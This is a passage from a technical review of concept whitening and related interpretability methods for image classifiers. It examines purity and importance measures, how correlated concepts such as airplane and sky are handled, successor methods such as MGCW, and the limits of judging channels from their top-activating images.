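An importance of 1 means the exchange made no difference. If the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the importance is 1.5. One can use the loss over all classes or the loss for recognising a single class, such as "bedroom".

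With the module in the sixteenth layer of a scene classifier, "airplane" was important for recognising an airfield but not a bedroom, for which its score was near 1. "Book" was important for recognising a library.

Whitening makes this test more reliable. If two channels carry nearly the same information, exchanging the values of one does little harm because the network can still use the other, so both appear unimportant. In a whitened layer, no weighted sum of the other channels can replace the exchanged one. A nonlinear function of them might, so the test can still underestimate a concept's contribution.

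The score can also overestimate a concept's importance. Shuffling the values of the "airplane" axis removes all the information it carries, which may include information about sky or runways. A high score shows that the classifier uses the axis, but whether it does so for airplanes depends on how pure the axis is. TCAV has the same problem with its concept vectors, though it measures the effect of a small step in a concept's direction rather than the loss of an entire channel, and it doesn't require retraining the network.

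### Skin lesions

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to 9,058 skin lesion images from the ISIC archive. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80 percent of the images to predict whether a lesion was malignant and tested it on the rest. They took two concepts, "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm", from the archive's records.

Balanced accuracy, which gives the malignant and benign classes equal weight, was 71.65 percent for the ordinary network and 72.26 percent with concept whitening, averaged over different positions of the module. "Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition" suggests that whitening may have helped because many channels of the ordinary network had correlations close to 1. But with about 1,800 test images, an accuracy near 72 percent has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the 0.6-point difference could easily be chance.

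The "age" axis was purer than the directions found by the other methods, while all methods were about equally good for "size". Age had an importance score of about 1, so the classifier made practically no use of that axis. Size was more important than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes in the sixteenth layer.

The most important axis was number 76, to which they had assigned no concept. In its ten highest-scoring images, the regions that most affected the score seemed to follow the lesion's border more consistently than on six other axes they examined. Doctors regard an irregular border as a stronger warning sign than size, so it would make sense for the network to detect one. In Duke Today's *accurate neural network computer vision without black box* (2020), Rudin said the method had "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset", which has no labels for irregular borders.

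That interpretation is still a guess based on ten images. Testing it would require a doctor to label the borders. One could then measure the AUC of axis 76 or give the concept its own axis. Chen and colleagues proposed this as future work.

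## Concepts that occur together, and whitening by groups

Most photographs of airplanes also show sky. Two channels that tracked these concepts perfectly would therefore be correlated, which whitening does not allow. Chen and colleagues raised this problem with the same example at the end of their 2020 paper, and conceded that complete decorrelation might be too strict for some tasks.

### What whitening does to "airplane" and "sky"

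In an example set of 100 photographs, 20 show an airplane in the sky, 30 show sky alone and 50 show neither. One channel outputs whether there is an airplane and another whether there is sky. Both outputs are scaled to mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.5. The table gives the outputs before and after ZCA whitening.

| Photographs | Number | Airplane, before | Sky, before | Airplane, after | Sky, after |
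|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane in the sky | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1.93 | 0.52 |
| Sky only | 30 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.86 | 1.26 |
| Neither | 50 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.26 | −0.97 |

Each new channel still has a correlation of 0.97 with its old concept, but the sky channel now responds less than half as strongly to a sky with an airplane in it as to an empty one. The airplane channel now responds differently to empty skies and to photographs without sky, although neither contains an airplane.

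Other whitening methods only move the distortion between channels. Cholesky whitening can keep the airplane channel exact, but photographs of airplanes then score 0 on the sky channel, the same as the average photograph. This is because the airplane channel is yes-or-no, so if the sky channel has zero correlation with it, photographs with and without airplanes must have the same average sky score. Two exact channels would have a correlation of 0.5, so whitening must distort at least one of them.

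When airplanes are rare, the distortion affects fewer images, but it is just as large for the images with airplanes. If only one photograph in 100 shows an airplane and half show sky, the two exact channels have a correlation of just 0.10. After ZCA, the airplane photograph still scores only 0.50 on the sky channel, compared with 1.01 for an empty sky.

Purity measured by AUC does not reflect any of this. In the table, both channels have an AUC of 1 before and after whitening, because every photograph with sky still outranks every photograph without it. But the gap between the two groups has shrunk from 2 to 1.48, so noise in the outputs would cause more errors.

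The objection has limits, because zero correlation does not prevent two concepts from being active in the same image. In one of the networks Chen and colleagues trained, an image of a person in bed scored high on both the "person" and "bed" axes. Whitening also removes correlation only between channels at the same location. In early layers, where each location covers a small patch, an airplane and the sky around it usually fall in different places, so even channels that detect each concept exactly need not be positively correlated. The problem should be worse in late layers, where a location covers much of the picture and the aligned axes are purest.

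Generative models, which learn to produce images like those in a training set, face the same difficulty. They often assume that the factors of an image, such as shape and colour, vary independently. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that if the factors are correlated, a model with one factor per coordinate cannot fit the data as well as possible, so training favours coordinates that mix factors. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) adds that no method can encode correlated factors in independent subspaces, even with full supervision.

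The 2021 paper instead proposes conditional independence, which requires subspaces to share no information once the correlated attributes are known. The exact channels above meet this requirement. The airplane channel is constant among photographs with airplanes, and also among those without, so it cannot vary with the sky channel within either group. But unlike whitening, testing for conditional independence requires labels for the training images.

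Coarse labels may not be enough either. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) considers attributes with unlabelled variants. For example, the label "airplane" could cover airplanes in flight and airplanes in a hangar, and only those in flight appear with sky. The paper proves that in such cases, enforcing independence given only the coarse label makes at least one representation lose information. Independence has to hold within each variant instead.

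Some methods don't penalise correlation. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that recombining its learned factors produces valid images. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, one disentanglement score was 0.837 when the factors were independent and about 0.80 when one to three pairs of factors were correlated. The scores from three training runs with independent factors varied by more than that difference. This suggests that separating factors does not require decorrelated coordinates, at least when the images are simple and the correlations mild.

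### A block-diagonal target

Chen and colleagues suggested sorting concepts into general topics. Channels in different topics would have to be uncorrelated, while channels within a topic could stay correlated. With "airplane" and "sky" in one topic and "bed" and "lamp" in another, the target for the covariance matrix might have the rows

- airplane: (1, 0.5, 0, 0);
- sky: (0.5, 1, 0, 0);
- bed: (0, 0, 1, 0.3);
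- lamp: (0, 0, 0.3, 1).

Such a matrix is block-diagonal, meaning its non-zero entries form square blocks along the diagonal. Each topic gets a subspace with several axes, and the subspaces are orthogonal to each other. Decorrelated batch normalisation does the reverse, removing correlation within groups of channels and leaving it between them.

Chen and colleagues did not say how to compute the transformation, but one way is to whiten fully and then multiply by the square root of the target matrix B, since

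Cov(B^(1/2)ẑ) = B^(1/2) I B^(1/2) = B.

If "airplane" and "sky" are the only channels in the layer and B contains their true correlation of 0.5, the two steps cancel and both channels stay exact.

B is hard to choose. Fixing it in advance requires knowing how strongly each pair of concepts should correlate. Letting the blocks take any value leaves the axes less determined than whitening does. Whitening two channels leaves one angle open, but a free block allows any invertible mixture of the two, which takes four numbers to specify, so the axes depend more on the concept labels. The topics must also be uncorrelated with each other, which is doubtful in scene photographs, where "outdoors" and "bedroom furniture" rarely occur together.

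*Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening* (2026) makes a related compromise for brain scans, whitening measurements in pairs before a linear classifier uses them. For matching regions in the left and right hemispheres, it uses a whitening strength of 0.3, where 1 is full whitening. Full whitening could remove a sign of disease here, because some regions may correlate more strongly in patients than in healthy people. For the volumes of grey matter and fluid within a region, it uses full whitening. The choice of pairs and strengths depends on knowledge about the brain that a general image classifier doesn't have.

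### Trees and masks

Three successors to concept whitening deal with related concepts, but all keep full whitening and an orthogonal Q. None replaces the identity target with a block-diagonal one.

The first arranges concepts in a tree. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, used 9,173 agricultural images in 21 classes, such as "apple" with the child concepts "Melrose" and "Fuji". In their alignment objective, images of a parent concept should score high on the parent's axis and also, with less weight, on the axes of its children. If parent p has N children and average output m_p, the terms for the axis q of a child c combine into

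qᵀ(m_c + m_p/N).

This is the original objective with the child's average shifted towards the parent's. (The pseudocode in the paper uses the child's own images for this step, so it is unclear which version produced the results.)

A second loss pushes images of concepts with the same parent at least a set distance apart, and images of concepts whose parents are siblings even further apart. This can change how images cluster, but the axes for "apple" and "Melrose" remain perpendicular and uncorrelated. Since every Melrose is an apple, the table for airplanes and sky also applies, with "Melrose" in place of "airplane" and "apple" in place of "sky". If 20 of 100 images show Melrose apples and 30 show other apples, the Melrose images score 0.52 on the whitened "apple" channel and the other apple images score 1.26.

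As evidence of interpretability, Dai and colleagues show plots and top-ranked images for a few concepts, but they report no purity scores. In an early layer, the five highest-scoring images on the original method's "Melrose" axis all showed weeds, while the tree version did better. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was 69.3 percent for the original method and 69.5 percent for the full tree version. The reported spread over five runs was three to four points, so the two accuracies are indistinguishable.

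Chen and colleagues could crop an airplane out of its surroundings because their concept images had bounding boxes. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Hou, Xu and Chen, 2024) deals with skin images, which usually show several concepts at once, such as irregular streaks and a bluish veil, and have labels only for the whole image. If two concepts often appear in the same image, their average outputs are similar, so the alignment step has little basis for telling them apart.

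They solve this by estimating where each concept is. A separate network learns to classify the concepts, and its weights for a concept give a map of how strongly each location supports that concept. Locations that score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 form a mask, and the concept's average includes only the whitened outputs inside the mask.

Hou and colleagues used 827 images with 12 concepts from Derm7pt. Masks raised the average concept AUC from 74.8 to 77.4 percent. Random masks reached 75.9, so over 40 percent of the improvement did not depend on finding the concept. For telling melanoma from harmless moles, the AUC was 89.5 percent for an ordinary network, 86.5 with the original concept whitening and 88.6 with masks, so masks recovered most of the lost performance. Masks give the alignment step cleaner examples but do not change the whitening requirement. Hou and colleagues leave softening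 the orthogonality constraint for correlated concepts to future work.

### Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening

Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening (MGCW), by Barton and colleagues, is the most recent successor and comes closest to the idea of topics. It assigns several axes to each broad concept, such as "beak" or "nape" (the back of a bird's neck). Some of these axes have a narrower label, such as "hooked beak". Others are free, meaning they belong to the broad concept but have no label of their own. The method can therefore use images labelled only "beak".

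The objective has two parts. The first is that of the original method, the average score of each narrow concept's images on its own axis. The second, multiplied by a constant λ, uses images with only a broad label. For an image with whitened output ẑ and a broad concept with the set of axes S, it adds

max over j in S of qⱼᵀẑ.

The maximum makes this a winner-takes-all rule. Suppose a picture of a blue nape scores 0.3 on the "white nape" axis, 0.1 on "red nape" and 0.5 on the free axis. Only the free axis then turns towards the picture, which makes similar pictures more likely to score highest on that axis. This resembles clustering, where each example is assigned to the nearest group and shifts that group's centre. In one test, a free axis for nape colour grouped together birds with a consistent colouring that had no label.

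Nothing guarantees this outcome, however. If the "white nape" axis had the highest score, the blue nape would shift that axis in its own direction and make it less pure. The rule also does not allow correlation within a subspace. All the axes are still whitened and perpendicular, so "subspace" here means a list of axes that compete for the same images.

Barton and colleagues tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, and on Places365 with object concepts from COCO. The larger set of bird concepts had 36 narrow concepts under 9 broad ones, and the larger set of object concepts had 38 under 4. They cropped concept images to the relevant part or object and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of eight positions of the module.

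On the larger bird set, MGCW had an average purity of 0.822 with the module at the seventh position, compared with 0.670 for the original concept whitening. It was ahead at every position on the bird data. On Places365, its largest gain was at the first position, and its advantage mostly disappeared in deep layers. Barton and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to neighbouring parts of a bird being easy to confuse, while animals, food and sports equipment are distinct enough for the original method.

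That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the subspaces, because MGCW also had the images with broad labels, while the original method received only the narrow concepts. A useful control would give these extra images to the original method, for example by adding an axis for each broad concept. Each point in the comparison also comes from a single trained network, so variation between runs is not measured.

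MGCW also leaves most of the unlabelled axes unchanged. With one free axis per broad concept, as in the nape example, the larger bird set uses 45 of the 512 axes in a late layer of a ResNet-18, or under 9 percent. Exploratory runs with several free axes per subspace trained stably, with accuracies between 73.8 and 75.7 percent on the bird data.

Adding the module to a ResNet-18 usually reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent and always by less than 5. The reduction was smallest at positions three and four. On Places365, it was among the largest at the eighth position, which Barton and colleagues selected as best for purity. They also tried three other architectures, placing the module in each at the position with the best validation accuracy. On the bird data, accuracy rose slightly in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 and fell slightly in VGG-16. On Places365, it fell by less than 2 percent in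 every architecture.

### Two values for the same purity

Barton and colleagues also compared MGCW with concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts and then classify the image using only those predictions. The table gives the average purity of both methods in a ResNet-18, plus two other MGCW scores from elsewhere in the paper.

| Concept set | Bottleneck, purity | MGCW, purity | MGCW, "baseline AUC" | MGCW, "masked AUC" |
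|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, small | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.691 | 0.834 |
| Birds, large | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.616 | 0.865 |
| Places365, small | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.759 | 0.861 |
| Places365, large | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.758 | 0.887 |

MGCW had higher purity than the bottleneck model in all four cases. But on the larger bird set, the bottleneck model scored 0.77, well above the original concept whitening's 0.670, so aligning axes does not by itself give higher purity than predicting concepts directly.

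It is unclear from the definitions why the "baseline AUC" for the larger bird set is only 0.616, when the purity of MGCW with the same architecture, concepts and layer is 0.82. Both scores count all other concepts as negatives, but purity uses only the concept's own axis, while baseline AUC "uses the full representation". This might mean that baseline AUC uses several axes at once, but the paper has no explanation of how. A misprint is unlikely, because baseline AUC is at least 0.1 below purity in every row.

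The gap is unexplained. If 0.616 is the better measure of how well one axis ranks its concept, MGCW scored below the 0.670 reported for the method it was meant to improve when it was tested on the larger bird set.

Masked AUC considers only axes and concepts within one broad category, so it measures, for example, how well "white nape" can be told from other nape colours. The rise from 0.616 to 0.865 is not an improvement due to training, because both scores come from the same network and are based on different comparisons. Barton and colleagues nevertheless present the rise on their poster as a sign that the hierarchy makes concepts cleaner.

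It may even point to a weakness. A narrow concept in the larger bird set has about 3 siblings and 32 concepts from other categories. If the concepts have similar numbers of images and both scores use the same axis, an AUC of 0.865 against siblings and 0.616 overall implies about 0.59 against the other parts of the bird. The "white nape" axis would then separate white napes from red ones well but hardly separate them from bellies or tails, even though the subspaces were meant to keep body parts apart.

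Barton and colleagues say that masked AUC is not well defined for the original method, which has no subspaces. But ranking white napes against other napes on a single axis requires only the labels, so one could run the same test on the original method, which would show whether the subspaces helped.

### Orthogonal concept vectors without whitening

Erogullari and colleagues separate correlated concepts without changing the network. They start from concept vectors that point, in effect, from the average output of images without a concept to the average of images with it. With the vectors, scaled to length one, as the rows of a matrix C, they then minimise

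L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit the network's outputs. The second term is the soft orthogonality penalty from the section on filters, applied to concept vectors instead.

The exact airplane and sky channels show why this can help. The vector for "airplane" is proportional to (1, 0.5), because photographs with airplanes also have more sky than other photographs. The vector for "sky" is proportional to (0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, even though the layer has a separate axis for each concept. Turning each vector outwards by about 27 degrees puts it on its own concept's axis, so the two become orthogonal.

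The scores along these vectors still have a correlation of 0.5, because the penalty constrains the vectors' directions, not the correlation between outputs. The penalty therefore avoids the distortion that whitening causes. It works this well only because the layer represents the two concepts at right angles. If the true directions were 60 degrees apart, the penalty would turn the vectors away from them.

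The main experiments used the last convolutional layers of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18. The data were celebrity portraits with 40 attributes and drawings of birds whose beak and tail types were correlated by design. Within 300 passes through the data, the vectors became almost completely orthogonal. In most cases their average AUC first rose, then settled slightly below its starting value. In a test on the portraits, values of the weight α between 0.0001 and 1 gave near-perfect orthogonality with a good AUC, while much larger values made the AUC drop sharply.

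Some concepts got worse, which the averages don't show. On the portraits, "pale skin" gained the most AUC, "black hair" barely changed and "young" lost the most. Some groups of attributes that often occur together improved, and others got worse.

One likely reason is that correlated concepts are useful evidence. A detector that is allowed to use the sky will find more small or blurred airplanes, as long as airplanes keep appearing in the sky. Forcing it to ignore the sky lowers accuracy on such photographs but should help it detect an airplane in a hangar. AUC measured on images with the usual correlations reflects only the drop in accuracy.

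Erogullari and colleagues therefore also tested using the vectors to change a network's outputs. In an image generator, adding the original "necktie" vector also gave people moustaches and glasses, while the orthogonal vector added little besides the tie. This evidence consists of example images. In a more controlled experiment, they stamped a date on 40 percent of the training portraits with blond hair and 0.5 percent of the others, so that a network would learn to use the stamp as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the stamped images and a tenth of the unstamped ones.

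Subtracting the original "timestamp" vector helped only slightly on stamped test images and clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. Subtracting the orthogonal vector gave good accuracy on both. The researchers had added the stamp and the box themselves as separate objects, so they knew what the correct separation was. A concept like "young" has no known correct separation, so the lower AUC could mean either that the vector lost part of the concept or that it stopped relying on other attributes.

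## Reading a channel from the images that activate it most

Measuring purity by AUC requires a concept to test for and images labelled with it. Most channels have neither. Concept whitening leaves almost all the axes of a wide layer without a label, and an orthogonality constraint assigns no labels at all. To find out what such a channel detects, people usually look at the images that activate it most:

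1. Run a set of images through the network, preferably ones it was not trained on, and record the channel's map for each.
2. Reduce each map to an activation score.
3. Sort the images by score.
4. Take the first few. Chen and colleagues showed 10 images per axis and Barton and colleagues showed 8, while *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used the top 20 of 50,000.
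5. Find the part of each image that matters to the channel.
6. Name what these parts have in common.

For step 5, one can cover part of the image and measure how far the score falls. Chen and colleagues moved a 32 × 32 pixel cover across each image in steps of five pixels and highlighted the places where covering lowered the score most. At the twelfth layer, the "horse" axis depended on areas that looked like horses' legs, and the "person" axis on hands and faces. At the sixteenth layer, the "horse" axis depended on the animal's body. In a picture containing both a book and a person, the highlighted area was correct for each axis. A quicker alternative is to crop the image to the patch from which the map's highest value is computed.

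### How the score changes the images

Different scores can rank different images highest for the same channel. Suppose one image produces a value of 8 at a single location and 0 elsewhere, as a small airplane might, and another produces 1 everywhere, as a plain blue sky might. The table gives their scores when the map has 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 locations and max pooling uses 2 × 2 blocks.

| Score | One strong location, 4 × 4 map | One strong location, 8 × 8 map | Weak response everywhere, either map |
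|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Mean of positive values | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Mean after max pooling | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The mean ranks the sky first, while the maximum ranks the airplane first. The pooled mean ranks the airplane first on the small map and the sky first on the large one. Because maps shrink with depth, the score itself can cause part of the difference between galleries from early and late layers.

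Chen and colleagues saw the top images in the second layer of their scene classifier change with the score used. With the mean, the top images for "bed" shared warm colours, but with the maximum they seemed to share boundaries between colours. The top images for "person" showed dense texture with the mean and vertical lights on a dark background with the pooled mean. Concept whitening also uses the score to train the axis, so a different score can change both the axis and the ranking of images along it, and the galleries do not separate these two effects. In an ordinary network the channel stays the same, so one could rank the images by several scores and check whether the channel's name still fits.

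### Readings after whitening

The top images on the "airplane" axis were pale objects on blue backgrounds at the second layer and airplanes at the sixteenth, and other axes changed in a similar way. At the sixteenth layer, the top images for "bed" and "person" also matched their labels, and those for attributes such as "metal", "wood" and "moist/damp" apparently did too. The network distinguished "bus" from "car" in both early and late layers.

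Chen and colleagues describe their readings of the early layers as discoveries, since the second layer has no airplane detector and the top images show what it uses instead. This is a reasonable use of top images, but it differs from their use at the sixteenth layer, where they confirm a label chosen in advance and the high AUC independently supports it. At the second layer, the top images are the only evidence for a new label, "pale object on blue", which nobody tested on other images.

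Barton and colleagues used top images in the same way to interpret their free axes. They supplied labelled examples of black, green, red and white napes, and included birds with blue napes among the general nape images without giving them a separate label. With the module at the seventh position, the top eight images on the "white nape" axis all showed pale or white napes, and most of those on the "red nape" axis showed red ones. The top images on the free axis showed birds with a consistent colouring that matched none of the four labels, and Barton and colleagues conclude that this axis had isolated the blue napes.

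They could have tested this conclusion directly by calculating the free axis's AUC for "blue nape", because they had selected the blue-nape images for the experiment and so knew which images showed one. The eight images that activate the axis most have a feature in common, but they don't show how many blue napes rank low on the axis or how many other birds rank among the blue napes.

Several of the top images for the "green nape" axis showed birds with no green on the nape in front of green foliage. Barton and colleagues attribute this to labelling errors. But the crops used as examples probably included some of the background, and green birds may often sit among leaves, so the axis could have come to respond to green even if the labels were correct. The top images reveal the problem, but they can't establish which explanation is right.

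Background was a wider problem in early layers. With the module at the first or second position, the images that most activated each axis were only loosely related and often seemed to activate it because of their backgrounds. Colour axes retrieved matching birds by the fifth or sixth position, while the "forked tail" and "tennis racket" axes didn't retrieve matching images until the seventh or eighth. That comparison shows only the highest-scoring image for each axis and position, so it gives little evidence about consistency.

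### What the top of the ranking leaves out

The fourth premise of the argument for whitening and orthogonality was that we can identify a channel's concept from the images that activate it most. This premise can fail even when all of those images show the same thing.

The gallery covers very little of the range, since the top 20 of 50,000 images are 0.04 percent of the set. As an example of what may lie further down, Chen and colleagues describe a picture of a sunset that ranked low on the "airplane" axis in early layers, where its warm colours counted against it, but climbed in later layers. They suggest that the network may use sky to detect airplanes. Nobody would have guessed this from the gallery, because all ten of the top images at the sixteenth layer showed airplanes. The AUC would probably not reveal it either, because the images without airplanes were crops of other objects, most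 of which contain little sky.

**The top images can only show what the dataset contains.** In the scene photographs, the "bench" axis retrieved slats and wood textures, and the "umbrella" axis retrieved tents. Chen and colleagues explain that an axis responds to similar-looking images when the dataset has none of the concept. Someone who did not know the labels would have called the "umbrella" axis a tent detector. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) raises the same objection to using real images and proposes synthesising images that maximise a channel's output instead.

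**Top images cannot separate a concept from its usual surroundings.** *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a channel that detects feathers. Its top images would probably be birds, and the viewer could not tell whether the channel responds to feathers, beaks, claws or the sky. Whitening does not help, for the same reason it can leave a polysemantic channel unchanged.

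The images that activate a channel most may not show a second concept that it responds to almost as strongly. Suppose a channel's scores average 10 for digital clocks, 8 for cauliflowers and 0 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the dataset has 50 clocks and 50 cauliflowers, the top ten images will include about 0.1 cauliflowers on average, so roughly nine times out of ten they will all be clocks, even though the channel responds to cauliflowers 80 percent as strongly. The top 80 would include over 30 cauliflowers.

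The bottom of the ranking matters as well. Whitened channels have a mean of zero, so they also take negative values, which can carry information unless a ReLU removes them. For example, the mixed channel v from the section on rotation had striped images at the top and red ones at the bottom. Similarly, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, used a model of each neuron to rank 1.2 million photographs and then described both the most and the least activating ones. According to the study, the top images alone would capture only half of what a neuron with graded responses encodes.

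### Prediction tests with people

If top images explain a channel, someone who has studied them should be able to predict how it responds to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from the top of the activation ranking and one from the bottom, activated the channel strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

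In the first experiment, the 10 participants were 92 percent accurate when the examples were photographs and 82 percent accurate when they were synthetic images made to maximise the channel's output. Without examples, accuracy was close to chance. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. So although synthetic images avoid the limits of a dataset, they were a poorer guide to how channels respond to photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues also cite later work by Geirhos and colleagues showing that such synthetic images can be misleading.

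A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and kind of examples. Accuracy was 73 percent with a single top photograph and 91 percent with nine top and nine bottom photographs. Showing more images tended to help, as did including images from the bottom of the ranking. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference.

Borowski and colleagues stress that these figures are an upper limit, because they chose the two photographs from opposite extremes to make the task as easy as possible. They also say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly. Participants don't have to name a concept to do the task. If a channel's top images all show birds against a blue sky, a participant can match blue with blue and be right every time, whether the channel detects feathers, birds or sky. Good predictions therefore show that the top images resemble each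 other, which isn't enough to support premise 4.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale in 2023. They covered 767 units from nine models, including three versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two vision transformers, and used 76,000 answers that passed their quality checks. With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80 percent for every model, which is what people would score if they knew the answer 60 percent of the time and guessed otherwise. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, despite large differences in size, training data and accuracy.

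They then made the task harder for two of the models, the standard ResNet-50 and a version trained on images with captions. The examples still came from the extremes, but the strongly activating photograph now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the channel's scores, and the weakly activating one was chosen similarly from the other end. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, which is still high in a ranking of over a million images, although more than 10,000 score above it. People's accuracy on a channel in the easy task was a poor predictor of how much worse they would do in the harder ones.

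This is the most direct evidence against premise 4. One could object that the photographs at the 99th percentile might belong to a separate mode of the channel's behaviour, which the examples did not cover. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the scores have a single peak and taper off smoothly, but a smooth distribution can still contain a second concept. In the example above, the scores of the clocks and cauliflowers together form a single hump because their averages are only two standard deviations apart. The drop in accuracy could come from hidden concepts or from weaker responses being harder to judge, but in either case the gallery lacked information people needed to judge the photographs.

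Concept whitening gave purer axes in late layers, but in most of the nine models, a unit's depth had little to do with how well people could predict it. The two findings are compatible, since an early channel for pale objects on blue may be easy to predict and still match "airplane" poorly. None of the nine models had a whitening layer or an orthogonality penalty, so the study does not show whether either would have helped. A fair comparison would run the same task on one network with and without the constraint. It would need many channels, because with 30 answers per channel, the standard error of a single channel's score is about 7 percentage points.

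The team estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet with human participants would cost around $25,000. To avoid this expense, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that makes the same choice between two images. They report that its scores correlate well with the human ones, and that a new experiment with people supported its predictions.

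Other automated methods judge the gallery itself. The 2026 study of neuron populations gives a vision-language model a neuron's top 20 images, with heat maps of where the neuron responds, and asks whether they show one visual feature or several unrelated ones. The study checks this approach with a prediction task on held-out images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calculates how clear and how polysemantic a set of example images is, and reports that these measures often did better than the participants in its user studies.

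SemanticLens also reports that training with dropout made concepts clearer but left the channels more redundant. This suggests that reducing redundancy through decorrelation won't necessarily make channels clearer. But a program that uses only the top images misses how a channel responds to other images, just as a person looking only at the top images does, however closely their judgments agree.

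### Counting concepts among the top patches

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, look for several concepts within the top of the ranking. They took the 50 patches that most activated each channel of a ResNet-50 and converted them to vectors with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. An algorithm then divided the vectors into two to five clusters. Three scores describe the result:

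- S, the separation of the clusters, is the average over all patches of (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the mean distance to the other patches in the same cluster and b is the mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster;
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match;
- D measures how clearly each cluster can be named, as the gap between its best and second-best matching text descriptions.

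All three scores can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar recalculate each one on 20 randomised versions of the data. They subtract the mean of the randomised scores from the original score and divide by the standard deviation of the randomised scores. A logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the result, z, to a number between 0 and 1, and the polysemanticity index is the product of the three numbers. A channel at chance level on every score has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125, and one that is two standard deviations above chance on every score has an index of 0.88³ = 0.68.

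In the last block of layers, channel 1680 had a high index. Its patches fell into two groups of similar size, one with column-like vertical structures and one with foliage and textured backgrounds. Channel 1721, which responded consistently to dog faces, had a lower index. The index was generally higher in the last block than in the one before it.

According to the paper's table, the index separated real channels in the last block from randomised data with an AUC of 0.987. (The text gives 0.599, which is probably a mistake.) This shows that the patches are not a random collection, but not that the index can tell polysemantic channels from others. Testing that would require a set of channels already known to be polysemantic or not.

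The baseline for S also has a problem. Gupta and Kumar say they randomise the patch vectors by rotating them all together. A rotation preserves distances, so the clusters and their separation should stay the same, and S would be at chance level for every channel. Yet S alone reportedly separated real channels from randomised ones perfectly, so they probably ran a different procedure from the one they describe.

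The index is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used the top 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking of channels correlated with the old one at only 0.42. When they used a different text model, the new D scores correlated with the originals at about 0.21. The index may be useful for comparing whole layers or finding candidates to inspect, but is not reliable enough to classify individual channels. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that it can miss concepts that activate a channel only moderately, like the cauliflowers in the example above.

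Their patch swaps go beyond looking at images. For 10 channels with a high index, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with another and measured the change in the channel's output:

- A patch from the same cluster raised the output by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range.
- A patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it, as did a patch taken from an unrelated channel.
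- Inserting a patch from the same cluster somewhere else in the image left the output at the original location almost unchanged.

Gupta and Kumar take this as proof that the clusters are features that cause the channel to respond. The first result supports that, but the second is odd. If a channel detects two concepts, a patch of either should activate it, and the patches in both clusters were among its top 50. Perhaps a piece of foliage no longer activates the channel when columns surround it. The swaps show that a channel responds more strongly to patches that fit the image they are pasted into, but not that it responds to two separate concepts. Pasting patches from both clusters into the same neutral images would be a better test.

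### What to add to a gallery

Three additions would make a gallery of top images much stronger evidence.

To show images from the whole range of activations on a pair of axes, Chen and colleagues divided the plane of the two axes into a grid and showed one random image from each cell. This revealed that most images lie near zero on both axes. For a single channel, one could show images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, the middle and the bottom. It helps to write down a name for the channel first and then use it to predict which of two lower-ranked images activates the channel more. With 20 pairs, someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time.

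People are good at finding something in common among ten pictures, so the names they give need a control. For a whitened layer, the obvious one is to mix galleries from random directions in the same layer with those of the real axes, without telling the judges which is which. The random directions are just as white as the axes, so any difference must come from how the axes are oriented. If judges name the random directions as readily and agree on them as often, the names are not evidence that the axes are special. For the free nape axis, this control would show whether a coherent set of eight birds is unusual in that layer.

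Of the three methods, only an intervention, which changes one thing in an image, can separate a concept from its surroundings. To test the "airplane" axis, one could paint out the airplane and keep the sky, then do the reverse. For "green nape", one could recolour the leaves and leave the bird alone. An edited image may look unlike anything in the training set, and the edges of the edit can themselves change the output. Each edit therefore needs a control, such as painting out an equally large piece of empty sky.

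## Information about other concepts that remains in whitened channels

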